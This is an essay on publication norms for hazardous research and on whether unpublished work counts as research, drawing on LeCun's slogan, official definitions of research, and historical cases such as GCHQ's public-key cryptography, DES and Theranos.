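# Publication norms for hazardous research, and whether unpublished work counts as research

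## What publication does in science, and the two questions at issue

Publication norms for hazardous research are the rules and habits by which researchers decide whether to release a result that someone could use to do harm. Publication here means making a result available to anyone who wants it, whether in a journal, a report or a blog post. Researchers mostly publish by default, because colleagues cannot check or build on work they cannot read. Nuclear physicists, cryptographers, virologists and, more recently, AI researchers have made exceptions for results they thought dangerous. These exceptions provoke an argument about risk and a more philosophical one about whether work that outsiders never see counts as science.

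Craig Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, describes one such case from his own experience. In 2025, while working on quantum computing at Google, he found a way to cut the resources needed for an attack on elliptic curve cryptography by a factor of ten. Elliptic curve cryptography secures cryptocurrencies, among other things, and the attack needs a kind of quantum computer that nobody has built yet. He had published similar improvements before, because defenders need to know what resources an attack requires. This time he met resistance. If suitable machines arrive within a few years, some companies will not have replaced their vulnerable systems by then, and the details might help attackers more than defenders. Gidney thinks machines are unlikely to arrive that soon, but he puts the probability at more than 10 percent.

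He could publish the full result, publish it without the dangerous part, or keep it to himself. He and his co-authors chose the second option. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives their estimates of the machine an attacker would need but withholds "the precise mechanics of the underlying attacks". It instead provides a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets others confirm that a claim is true without learning how to do the thing claimed. Babbush and Neven announced the work for Google in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026), where they reported a roughly twentyfold reduction in the physical hardware needed and urged other teams to release such results the same way.

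The secret lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, worked out the main ideas from the Google group's earlier papers and posted circuits that needed similar resources. Gidney congratulated him and concluded that "we should just publish openly." One episode is weak support for that conclusion, particularly because Gidney's own group had published a key ingredient four months before the proof came out. He also had other reasons, which come up later.

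### Four jobs that usually go together

The compromise was possible only because publishing a result does several things at once, and a researcher can do some of them without the others. Roosendaal, Geurts and Van der Vet (2002), in *Integration of Information for Research and Education*, distinguish four functions of scientific communication: spreading a result (awareness), exposing it to checking (certification), establishing who was first (registration) and storing the result for later use (archive). libfocus' *Tracing and locating the scholarly journal* (2026), a short history by a librarian, adds professional reward and the building of scholarly communities. Alberts (2004), in *Introductory Remarks*, to a symposium on journals, adds the obligations an author takes on by publishing. These additions depend on the first four functions, since a university, for example, can hardly promote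 someone for a discovery it cannot read or date.

For a long time journals did all of this together, though checking was a late addition. The first scholarly journals appeared in 1665. Peer review is the checking of a work by other specialists, usually before a journal or conference accepts it. For example, a statistician reading a flu study for a medical journal might ask why the second table has forty fewer patients than the first. Formal peer review began in the eighteenth century and, according to libfocus, took another two hundred years to become universal, so much of the science of those centuries reached readers without it.

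A referee's approval does not make a result true. Roosendaal and colleagues follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that to accept a statement into the literature is to judge it worth criticising further, not to guarantee it. Publication lets others check a work but does not ensure that anyone will. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for independent verification in a pilot sample of ten published papers on AI alignment and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and ten are too few to estimate the rate of verification reliably (the confidence interval runs up to about 28 percent), but they are enough to show that a published paper has not necessarily been checked.

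The most common way to separate the four jobs is the preprint, a paper posted publicly before peer review. Anyone who read Schrottenloher's circuits in June was reading a preprint. A preprint spreads, dates and stores a result, while certification comes later or not at all. MSP's *Background*, a mathematics publisher's account of its own trade, acknowledges that authors can now easily get dissemination, registration and archiving by other means. The abstract of *Online Archives for Peer-Reviewed Journal Publications* predicts that journals will need to supply only the peer review, since authors will post their own papers before and after it. Some groups already review papers on a preprint server and list their verdicts online, leaving distribution to the server.

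Scientists can also establish priority without publishing. Zuckerman (1988), in *Intellectual Property and Diverse Rights of Ownership in Science*, recalls that Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, so feared what he called "philosophical robbery" that he left sealed and dated accounts of his discoveries with the Royal Society. French scientists deposited sealed notes with their Academy for the same purpose. These deposits let scientists prove they had been first without revealing what they had found. Zuckerman compared the custom to a then-new procedure in mathematics for announcing that one has a proof without giving its details. That procedure was an early form of the zero-knowledge proof, so Gidney's compromise has a precedent in these sealed deposits.

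Governments store secret research without spreading it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites two American laws that restrict the spread of information. The Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid the publication of a patent application that bears on national security. A classified report may stay in an archive for decades, where cleared colleagues can consult and perhaps correct it, while people without clearance have to repeat the work.

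Google's release of March 2026 spread the estimates, established that the group had the circuits, and let outsiders test that claim, but it stored nothing that a later researcher could build on. The security firm Trail of Bits found flaws in the public proof code and used them to produce a "proof" that beat Google's on every measure, with no advance in quantum computing behind it (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google repaired the code, and its scientific claims stood. Outsiders caught the flaws because they could read the code, but they could not look for errors in the circuits, which they had never seen.

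### Why secrecy needs a justification

Scientists regard publishing their findings as more respectable than keeping them secret. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic explanation in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He argued that scientists hold one another to four norms, including "communism", by which he meant common ownership of goods (later writers often say "communalism"). Under this norm, every finding belongs to the community because it builds on the work of other people, past and present, and the discoverer can claim only recognition and esteem. Boyle's heirs, for example, have no say in who uses Boyle's law. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm".

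Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, the English natural philosopher who kept important discoveries to himself. Colleagues admired his talent and perhaps his modesty, but they disapproved of his silence, even though nobody suspected him of a bad motive. Merton quotes Aldous Huxley's verdict that such a man is "selfish and anti-social".

The norm of publishing results is supported by the way science assigns credit and checks for fraud. Zuckerman points out the paradox that scientists can own a result only by giving it away, since their peers grant no credit for a finding they have never seen. Merton thought fraud was rare in science, and he attributed this to scrutiny by fellow experts who can verify results, since he saw no evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. Fraud may be more common than he supposed, but his reasoning still explains why colleagues expect a justification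 from scientists who withhold results, because those results avoid the scrutiny that everyone else's must undergo.

Scientists do not always follow the norm of open publication. Zuckerman cites a 1986 survey in which a quarter of industry-funded university scientists in biotechnology reported research they could not publish without the sponsor's consent. Those who want to withhold work still bear the burden of proof. When computer scientists argued in 2018 over papers that might do harm, everyone quoted in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* treated openness as the default. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University wanted researchers to publish such work with a discussion of remedies. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, wanted some of it withheld, but only in rare cases.

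None of Merton's examples of secrecy involves a dangerous discovery. Cavendish withheld his work out of modesty and the patent-holders wanted exclusive rights, so a norm drawn from these cases does not tell us what to do with a result that might give someone a weapon. But a researcher who withholds such a result can meet the burden of proof. Navaie, who starts from Merton's norms, proposes a code for AI safety research that asks for openness but also provides a four-level disclosure scale and a procedure for ruling on hazardous information. Under such a code, researchers who withhold results must say so and explain why.

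### Dangerous results, and results that are merely missing

Two terms that describe the exceptions are dual-use research and information hazard. Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a study of how a popular bicycle lock fails is useful to both the manufacturer and thieves. An information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that arises from spreading true information. A family that announces its holiday dates online creates a small one by telling strangers when the house will be empty. Information hazards come in several kinds, and the differences matter when weighing harm against benefit. Neither term implies the other, because the holiday dates are not research and plenty of dual-use research is safe to publish.

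Withholding means deciding not to publish all or part of a result, for any reason. The definition is this broad because the everyday reasons are seldom noble, and withholding can itself be hazardous. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* recalls that the drug company SmithKline Beecham concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour among them.

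Most unpublished work is more ordinary than that. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) followed up 5,057 hypotheses that economists had registered in advance between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, results were publicly available for 42 percent of them. The study found little evidence that null results go missing more often than others. Fear of misuse is also unlikely to explain the gap in a field like economics, so someone who knows only that a study was never published knows almost nothing about why.

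Researchers who worry about misuse often publish their findings but withhold some of the details. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, the researchers acknowledge that manipulators could use their method. They withhold the working templates but publish the measurements, reasoning that manipulation services are already being sold and that defenders need the numbers more than attackers do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models can bring people with little biological training up to expert level on some tasks, but omits operational details. Both teams argue that hiding the finding itself would leave policymakers ignorant of a risk they have to manage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports this argument, since it lists information hazards,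 legal limits and classified data among the reasons why nobody can say with confidence how much AI adds to biological and chemical risks.

### Two questions

Disputes about publishing hazardous research tend to confuse the question of whether unpublished work counts as research (or science, since people use both words) with the question of whether a researcher should publish a given result. The first question is about a category, so a single answer should cover every case. The second has to be answered separately for each result, because it depends on who could misuse the result, who needs it, and how soon someone else will find it anyway.

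Whether unpublished work counts as research does not settle whether to release it. Gidney plainly regards finding his circuits as research, and they were the same circuits before and after Schrottenloher posted his. Gidney also thinks he should have published them. But even if work must be public to count as science, it may still be right to withhold a result. A physicist who blogs as 4 Gravitons takes roughly this position in *Does Science Require Publication?*. He is willing to say that the secret wartime atomic bomb project was not science, because later bomb-builders have had to reinvent most of it, though he partly retracts this because the project's scientists wrote reports for one another. He also allows that we may be glad other countries find the work slow. He and Gidney lean opposite ways on both questions without either contradicting himself.

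Professional rules also distinguish research from publication. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's code for research on human beings, editors should not accept reports of research that breaches it. A guest author relied on that clause in Retraction Watch's *The CDC hepatitis B study is unethical and must never be published* (2026). The work is still described as "research" in the clause that forbids its publication. The clause concerns how researchers treated people rather than whether their results are dangerous, but the same reasoning applies. Computer-security researchers interviewed for *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) compared the two cases. They agreed that a paper should stay unpublished if publishing it would cause the harm, as with confidential information. They disagreed about work whose harm was already done. Many would refuse to publish it,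 some would publish it if the results were useful, and one participant thought everything should be published. Their disagreement was about what to do with the work, not whether it was research.

Confusing the two questions can mislead both laboratories and their critics. A laboratory may argue that its internal work is good science and assume that this justifies keeping it internal, while a critic may argue that secret work is not science and assume that this obliges the laboratory to publish. Merton's remark that "science" is a "deceptively inclusive word" helps to separate the questions. People use the word for a set of methods, for the knowledge those methods have produced, and for the values that scientists hold. A careful, unpublished result is science in the first sense, but it adds nothing to the knowledge others can use, and withholding it goes against scientists' values. A definition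 of science cannot settle the question about publication, which is whether withholding the result is justified.

A withheld result loses outside scrutiny, which matters to both questions and is probably why people confuse them. The loss has to be weighed against the danger of publishing, and it is also the main reason for denying that the work is research. But a withheld result can still receive some scrutiny, as when a second team under the same restrictions repeats the experiment. The argument over the word "research" is largely about whether that limited scrutiny is enough.

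## Does research have to be published to count as research?

The best-known recent argument that research must be published to count came from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern artificial intelligence (AI) who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In late May 2024, Elon Musk invited people to apply to his AI company, xAI, and LeCun replied with a sarcastic list of reasons not to. Musk asked what "science" LeCun had done in the past five years, and LeCun answered that he had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022. He then told another user that "if it's not published, it's definitely not science." Musk called this "one of the dumbest things anyone has ever said", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Mocks Meta AI Chief*.

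In a longer post, LeCun argued that research counts as science only if it is correct and reproducible, and that the researcher has to publish it in enough detail for others to check. Without peer review and attempts at reproduction, he said, the method may be flawed and nobody will build on the work. He allowed that a researcher who turned an unpublished discovery into a product might die rich, but would still be "a bit bitter and largely forgotten". In another post, which VentureBeat quotes, he warned that technological progress "would slow to a crawl" if researchers stopped sharing papers.

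After some pushback, he restated his view. Tim Higgins of the Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted by EMEA Tribune (2024), quotes him as saying that science progresses as people verify, reproduce and improve on one another's ideas, and that research nobody publishes "in some way" will probably have no impact. This is a much weaker claim, because he had originally said that unpublished work isn't research and was now only predicting that it would probably have no impact. Someone could accept that prediction and still count unpublished work as research.

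In LeCun's longer post, the slogan reads "If you do research and don't publish, it's not Science". Taken literally, this means that unpublished work can be research but not Science with a capital S, a distinction his critics missed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, replied that companies do plenty of science and that LeCun had confused discovery with publication, the usual way of sharing discoveries.

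LeCun and Musk both had an interest in the answer. Higgins points out that Meta and Google had for years attracted academics by letting them publish, and Musk was now competing for the same people. In Semafor, Albergotti (2024) thought the quarrel was really about whether researchers or entrepreneurs are more valuable. LeCun has since left Meta (Fortune, 2025), and his argument can be judged without considering anyone's recruiting.

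### LeCun's argument, step by step

His reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Work is science only if it is correct and reproducible.
2. Only checking by outsiders can show that it is correct and reproducible.
3. Outsiders can check only what its authors have published.
4. So unpublished work is not science.

LeCun's conclusion does not follow, even if all three premises are true. Suppose a chemist measures the melting point of a new compound ten times, gets it right, writes everything down and locks the notebook in a drawer. Anyone with the notebook could reproduce her result. The premises show only that people without the notebook cannot tell that the result is correct. To conclude that her work is "not science", LeCun would need to add that work becomes science only once outsiders have actually confirmed it. That requirement would also disqualify much of the published literature, including,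 it seems, all ten of the alignment papers in Navaie's pilot sample.

The premises are also doubtful. Science doesn't have to be correct, since a lot of good science has turned out to be wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists who thought heat was a fluid still measured it carefully, and later chemists used their measurements. If only correct work were science, nobody could say today which of this year's papers qualify. McGarty (2024), in *Does Science Demand Publication?*, cites figures from a news item in *Nature* showing that retractions of European biomedical papers rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021, and that two-thirds of them were for misconduct. These figures show that some published work is neither correct nor honest. They don't support McGarty's conclusion that many published papers are useless, because a small rate can quadruple and remain small, and because editors may have become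 better at catching fraud.

Reproducibility is a more reasonable requirement, though scientists disagree about how central it is. Discover's *Is Reproducibility Really Central to Science?* agrees with a critic named Drummond that the strongest support for a hypothesis comes from several different methods that give the same answer. A single reproducible result can mislead, as when a badly calibrated thermometer gives the same wrong reading every time. But the article insists that reproducibility has to come first, since findings that nobody can reproduce support nothing, however many there are. One-off events need some allowance, because astronomers cannot rerun a supernova, though they can reanalyse the recordings. Whether or not the event can be repeated, the researcher has to leave a record from which another competent person could check the work, such as the chemist's notebook.

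Insiders can do some of the checking, and a second team in the same company may be glad to prove the first one wrong. LeCun's best support here is the philosopher Helen Longino's argument, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), that results become objective through criticism from people with different background assumptions. Colleagues with the same training and employer tend to share their assumptions, and so do not notice them. Outsiders can catch what they miss, as Trail of Bits did on a small scale when it found flaws in Google's proof code. But Longino's argument is for variety among critics. A company can get that variety without publishing, by hiring an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, and a public field can lack it if everyone in the field studied with the same few professors.

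The weakest premise is that checking needs publication. Journal referees read a manuscript before it appears, usually in confidence, so the peer review that LeCun values is a check on unpublished work. Part of the trouble is that "publish" has two meanings. 4 Gravitons reports that during the quarrel the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder distinguished putting a result in a journal from making it public in any form. She thought that science requires only the latter, and LeCun's "in some way" suggests that he would agree. Checking doesn't require even that, since a few competent readers are enough. Publication adds readers the author would never have thought to ask, some of whom may find the work decades later.

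Delayed publication raises another difficulty. McGarty's counterexample is Charles Darwin, who set out his theory of natural selection in an essay in 1844 and published extracts from it only in 1858. If unpublished work is not science, the essay was not science for fourteen years and then became science without any change to its text. Andrew Oh-Willeke, commenting on the 4 Gravitons post, generalised this argument. Physicists often hold back big results until an agreed date, and the team that measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, analysed its data in encrypted form until the end. Nobody doubts that they were doing science in the meantime. He concluded that if a long delay does not stop work from being science, publication cannot be what makes it science.

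A defender of LeCun can reply that some descriptions become true only later. A goal in the tenth minute becomes the winning goal only when the match ends, and perhaps Darwin's essay likewise became a contribution to science in 1858. 4 Gravitons gave a similar answer, that delays matter little unless they last for lifetimes, and that "science" describes what a community does systematically rather than what one person did once. This defends part of the slogan, but only as a claim about contributions. Darwin was already doing research when he wrote the essay, just as the scorer was already playing football in the tenth minute.

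### What officials count as research

Governments have had to define research for practical purposes, and they have mostly not made publication a condition. The broadest definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, whose *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) helps statisticians everywhere count research spending consistently. The manual defines research and development as creative and systematic work that aims to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. To qualify, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic (planned, budgeted and recorded), and transferable or reproducible. A special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug counts as research and development, but a hospital's routine blood tests do not, because nobody is trying to learn anything new from them.

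The last of the five criteria is close to LeCun's own requirement, but it does not involve publication. The OECD says results "cannot remain tacit" because knowledge that stays in a researcher's head may be lost. It expects businesses to protect their results by secrecy or some form of intellectual property, and to record them for their other researchers. It also accepts that the publication of basic research may occasionally be restricted for national security. The chemist's notebook therefore meets the criterion, at least if her colleagues have access to it, but even a brilliant idea does not if she never writes it down.

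Statisticians have good reason to define research broadly enough to include unpublished work. National accounts now treat research as an investment that builds up a stock of knowledge, and a firm's private knowledge is part of what it paid for. Although a definition made for counting money is a limited guide to what science is, this one has worked for more than half a century without treating "reproducible" and "published" as the same thing.

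The UK's funding bodies use a definition of research that looks much closer to LeCun's. They grade university research through the Research Excellence Framework (REF) and use the results to distribute around £2 billion a year. In REF 2029 (2025), the guidance for the next round, the work that universities submit counts for 55 percent of the overall grade. To be eligible, that work must be the product of research, which the funding bodies define, as they did in 2021, as "a process of investigation leading to new insights, effectively shared".

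Under the REF 2029 rules, as updated in January 2026, confidential reports count as "effectively shared", and so meet that part of the REF's definition of research. Researchers produce these reports for a company, government body or other sponsor and lodge them with it, and the reports remain unpublished because they are commercially or otherwise sensitive. A university may submit one if the sponsor agrees. The university can name panel members who would have a conflict of interest, and the assessors work under a confidentiality agreement. The report does not appear in the published list of submissions, and the REF team destroys its copy once it is no longer needed for the assessment. British experts thus routinely have the means to judge work that the public will never see, which makes it hard to argue that research must be published to be checked.

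The REF definition does exclude some secret work, because a confidential report needs a recipient. If a university virologist gets a worrying result and, on her own initiative, locks it in a safe without sharing it with anyone, her work is not research under the plain wording of the REF definition. For it to count, she would need to write a report for a sponsor or a government body. Of the official definitions discussed here, this one is the most awkward for people who withhold results for safety reasons.

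American rules on human subjects define research without reference to publication. The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people, defines it as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, which is roughly knowledge that applies beyond the people in the study. A hospital that times its own queues in order to shorten them is probably not doing research, but it probably is if it designs the study to learn how queues affect patients in general. The test is the purpose of the work at the outset, before anyone knows whether there will be anything to publish. The federal Office for Human Research Protections has said that a plan to publish does not by itself turn a hospital's quality-improvement project into research, and that such a project can be research without one. Journalism and oral history about particular individuals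 fall outside the definition, although journalists and oral historians publish nearly all of this work.

The regulation covers work designed to "develop or contribute" to knowledge. An investigator can develop knowledge without sharing it, so unpublished work can qualify even if "contribute" requires publication, as a defender of LeCun might argue. Publication would also be a bad test because the definition determines which studies need ethical review before they begin. If only published work counted, an experimenter could avoid review by promising not to publish, and the subjects of secret experiments probably need protection more than most.

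Publication is part of the definition of research in American export control. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and a transfer can be as simple as a conversation with a foreign student in an American laboratory. Universities can mostly ignore this because the regulations exempt the results of "fundamental research", meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The definition goes back to a directive President Reagan issued in 1985.

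The exemption depends on whether the researchers are free to publish, not on whether they do. A sponsor may review a draft to protect its patents or confidential information if this delays publication only temporarily. If the sponsor can veto the paper, the laboratory can lose the exemption and, depending on the technology, may then need a licence before discussing the work with some foreign colleagues. A group that lets a government sponsor block dangerous results as a precaution may therefore lose this legal protection.

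The vetoed work is still research under these rules. The condition about publishing applies only to whether research counts as "fundamental", and the laboratory can continue the same experiments under a licence. Officials needed a category for open work because there is little point in controlling information that everyone will soon be able to read.

### Four claims in one slogan

LeCun's slogan that unpublished work is "not science" can mean that such work is not inquiry at all, that it is not part of shared science, that it gives outsiders no evidence, or that its author deserves no credit for it. People who argue about the slogan often attack one of these claims while their opponents defend another.

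Karl Popper had a better argument than LeCun does for the claim that unpublished work is not inquiry. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories and observatories on his island and writing papers whose results happen to agree with those of our own scientists. Popper denied that Crusoe would be doing science in the full sense, because he has nobody to correct his prejudices and never has to explain his work to someone who has not done it, which Popper counted as part of scientific method. On this view, Crusoe has been somewhat lucky if his answers are right.

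However, a few sceptical colleagues would remove most of Popper's objection to Crusoe's work, even if Crusoe never published it. Even alone he is plainly investigating something, since he forms hypotheses and drops the ones that fail. Unpublished work can also meet the official definitions in the OECD's criteria and the Common Rule, and the export rules are written on the assumption that some research is not open. Only the REF gives any support to the claim that research must be published, and only for results that have not been shared with anyone. So research does not have to be published to count as research, though it does have to be an investigation that someone else could check from the record.

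LeCun should have said that unpublished work is not part of shared science, which is mostly true. 4 Gravitons gives the example of the alchemists, who had begun to learn things that chemists would later want to know. They feared what their knowledge might bring, so they published almost entirely in code, and their discoveries did not add up to general progress. That progress came when natural philosophers started writing to one another as clearly as they could. The example is uncomfortable for anyone who withholds results today, because the alchemists had a similar motive. It is a little too neat as history, since bad theories also held the alchemists back. But secrecy does make others repeat the work, as later bomb-builders had to, and for this reason 4 Gravitons describes military research and some corporate research as less than full-fledged science.

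Export rules come closest to officially requiring that work be shared to count as research, since they set apart work that researchers share broadly. But sharing is a matter of degree. The internal reports of a wartime bomb project or a large AI company may have more expert readers than a journal article in an obscure field. A result that circulates among two thousand people with security clearances is part of science only for them.

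LeCun's restatement, that unpublished research will probably have no impact, needs a similar qualification, because a company can change the world with knowledge it keeps to itself. Marcus points out that nobody will soon forget Musk's electric cars, satellite network and reusable rockets. But customers can use these products without learning how to build them, so the effect on other people's research may still be small.

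Unpublished work may offer outsiders little evidence, because they have only the word of the people who did it. How much that word is worth depends on whether those people would have said the same thing if the result had been different. In an invented example, half of all new solvents are safe. Manufacturers of safe solvents always announce that their internal tests went well, and manufacturers of unsafe ones make the same announcement four times out of five. Hearing the announcement should raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that a solvent is safe from 50 percent to only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 percent.

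Suppose that an independent inspector reads the confidential data, passes every safe solvent, and mistakenly passes one unsafe solvent in ten. If she passes this one, the probability that it is safe rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 percent, although the public has still not seen the data. The claim therefore holds for bare announcements but gets weaker as independent checking improves. A working product is also evidence. A rocket that lands upright shows that its engineers know something, although it does not show which of their explanations is right. Publication still has one large advantage over inspection, because outsiders do not have to trust the inspector or whoever chose her.

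None of the official definitions addresses whether outsiders have reason to believe the results. The OECD's criterion of reproducibility comes closest, but a firm can meet it entirely in-house. A company that calls its unpublished safety tests research may therefore well be using the word correctly, but this gives the public no reason to accept the findings.

Saying that unpublished work is not research may mean that it deserves no credit. LeCun's warning about dying forgotten fits this reading, and there is a sensible reason not to credit scientists who keep their results to themselves. If one group keeps a discovery secret and a second group makes it independently five years later and publishes, everyone who uses the discovery has the second group to thank. If the first group could then claim the credit, researchers would have less reason to publish.

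On the other hand, the first group did the same difficult work five years earlier, and a historian tracing who first understood it has to include them. Government cryptographers have won belated recognition in this way. The REF also rewards unpublished work. Its panels assess all forms of output on an equal basis, so a confidential report can earn its university money just as an article can, although it will do little for the author's reputation among people who never hear of it.

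Crediting only published research is a bad rule when the results are dangerous. A researcher who releases a hazardous discovery gets the credit, even if someone else made it earlier and withheld it because of the hazard. British-style confidential assessment could give the more cautious researcher some credit, provided that a sponsor or government body was willing to take the report.

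## Discoveries that were kept secret, as tests of the answer

The government cryptographers who were recognized late worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Their case is a good test of LeCun's slogan because researchers in America made the same discoveries a few years later and published them.

### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key beforehand, and governments and banks paid couriers to carry the keys. Public-key cryptography removes the need for couriers. The recipient gives everyone a key that locks messages and keeps private the only key that unlocks them.

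James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, argued in an internal report of 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but he had no practical way to build it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy while recovering them from their product is very hard. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, tried to find a mistake in Cocks's idea and failed, but in the process he found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a tapped line.

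Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea in 1976, along with what was essentially Williamson's method. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, published the system now called RSA in 1977. Cocks's scheme is a special case of it. GCHQ said nothing publicly until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Cocks's mathematics was as correct in 1973 as the MIT group's was in 1977, and Williamson's attempt to refute it was the kind of criticism that LeCun wanted from outsiders. This was clearly research. But GCHQ could not fully check whether the method was secure. A short proof shows that the intended recipient can unlock a message, but nobody has ever proved that an eavesdropper cannot. People trust RSA against ordinary computers because many clever people have tried to break it for almost fifty years without success. In a 1976 note, Williamson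 admitted to doubts about the whole theory because he could not prove that his own method was secure. A handful of cleared colleagues, however able, could not have settled those doubts.

Almost all of the impact came from the published version, which went on to protect online shopping and banking. GCHQ made little use of its own version, partly because the computers of the day were too slow. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, Ellis reportedly told him that the Americans had done much more with the idea than the British had. This supports LeCun's weaker claim that unpublished research will probably have no impact. But in a history he wrote for the agency in 1987, Ellis observed that cryptographers' work, unlike most scientists' work, which gains value by spreading, is most valuable when adversaries know the least.

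The public discoverers also won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman received it for 2002, and Diffie and Hellman for 2015. Historians nonetheless now name Ellis, Cocks and Williamson as the first discoverers, which they can do only because the three men left dated reports. Cocks worked out his scheme one evening at home, where security rules forbade him to write it down, so he had to keep it in his head overnight. If he had never written it down, it would have failed the OECD's test, and nobody could have credited him.

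### What IBM knew about DES

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the American government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole cipher, including eight small tables that scramble the data, but not the reasons for choosing those tables. Outsiders therefore knew what was being withheld, whereas they had no idea that GCHQ was hiding anything. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's counterpart to GCHQ, had been involved in the design, and critics suspected it of planting a secret weakness.

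In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference carries through the cipher. The method easily broke several ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well and became much weaker when Biham and Shamir replaced its tables with random ones. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). His team had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, they did not explain this choice, because doing so would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

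There is good evidence for Coppersmith's claim, which would otherwise deserve little credence because he made it four years after other people had published the discovery. IBM's tables had been public since 1975, and tables chosen in ignorance of the attack would very probably not have resisted it so well. Nobody could alter this evidence afterwards, and outsiders could understand it once they had found the method themselves. GCHQ's claim, by contrast, rests mostly on its own files.

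The secrecy made an honest precaution look just like sabotage for some fifteen years. It also left other designers unaware of a danger they needed to guard against. Differential cryptanalysis broke some of their ciphers, including FEAL, which the Japanese company NTT published in 1987. Critics of DES had to guess the purpose of its tables and guessed wrong, but they could see that its key was only 56 bits long. Diffie and Hellman warned in 1977 that this was too short. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proved them right in 1998 by building a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

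### The closed community of the Manhattan Project

IBM's designers and the GCHQ cryptographers had few readers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had enough scientists to form their own scientific community. It could also draw on physicists who had already agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, held a weekly colloquium where scientists from different groups could hear about one another's problems. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, disliked the colloquium because he wanted each person to know only what his job required.

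An incident at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, supports Oppenheimer's view. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed that the staff were storing uranium in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction, and Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman to explain the danger. Plenty of people at Oak Ridge could have spotted the problem if they had known what the uranium was for, but Groves's rule had kept that from most of the staff. Secrecy between colleagues thus hindered checking more than secrecy towards the public did.

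The blogger at 4 Gravitons, who hesitated over whether to call the project science, argued that the Soviets mostly had to start from scratch, "aside from some smuggled atomic secrets". This understates the smuggling. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, followed it closely. Still, Soviet physicists had to repeat many measurements, partly because they could not be sure the stolen papers were genuine. They had a record of the work but could not question the people who wrote it. That was a loss to shared science, though few people would regret it in this case.

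The atomic bombs dropped in August 1945 proved to outsiders that the Manhattan Project physicists knew how to build such a weapon, without showing how it worked. Within days, the American government released an official history, the Smyth Report, which described the physics in general terms and publicly credited many of the scientists. Most of the details stayed secret, but the scientists had colleagues to check their work from the start of the project.

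### Theranos and "stealth research"

These three cases make secret research look better than it is, because people tell stories about secrets that turned out to be true. Theranos, a blood-testing company, is a counterexample. According to Salon's *Why “stealth research” is the bane of scientific inquiry*, investors valued it at $10 billion in 2014 because of false claims that its machine, the Edison, could test for hundreds of diseases using a few drops of blood from a fingertip.

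John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable research, criticised Theranos in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in February 2015. He said the company was doing "stealth research", making claims that no outside scientist had reviewed. He did not show that its tests were inaccurate, and could hardly have done so when the company had published so little. He would have been right to complain even if the tests had worked, because doctors were being asked to rely on them.

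The people who exposed Theranos did not need it to publish anything. Two employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, saw tests fail quality checks and failed to persuade management to act. They talked to regulators and to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, who published his first article in October 2015. Federal inspectors examined the laboratory, and in 2016 the company voided two years of results from its Edison blood-testing devices. In January 2022, a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

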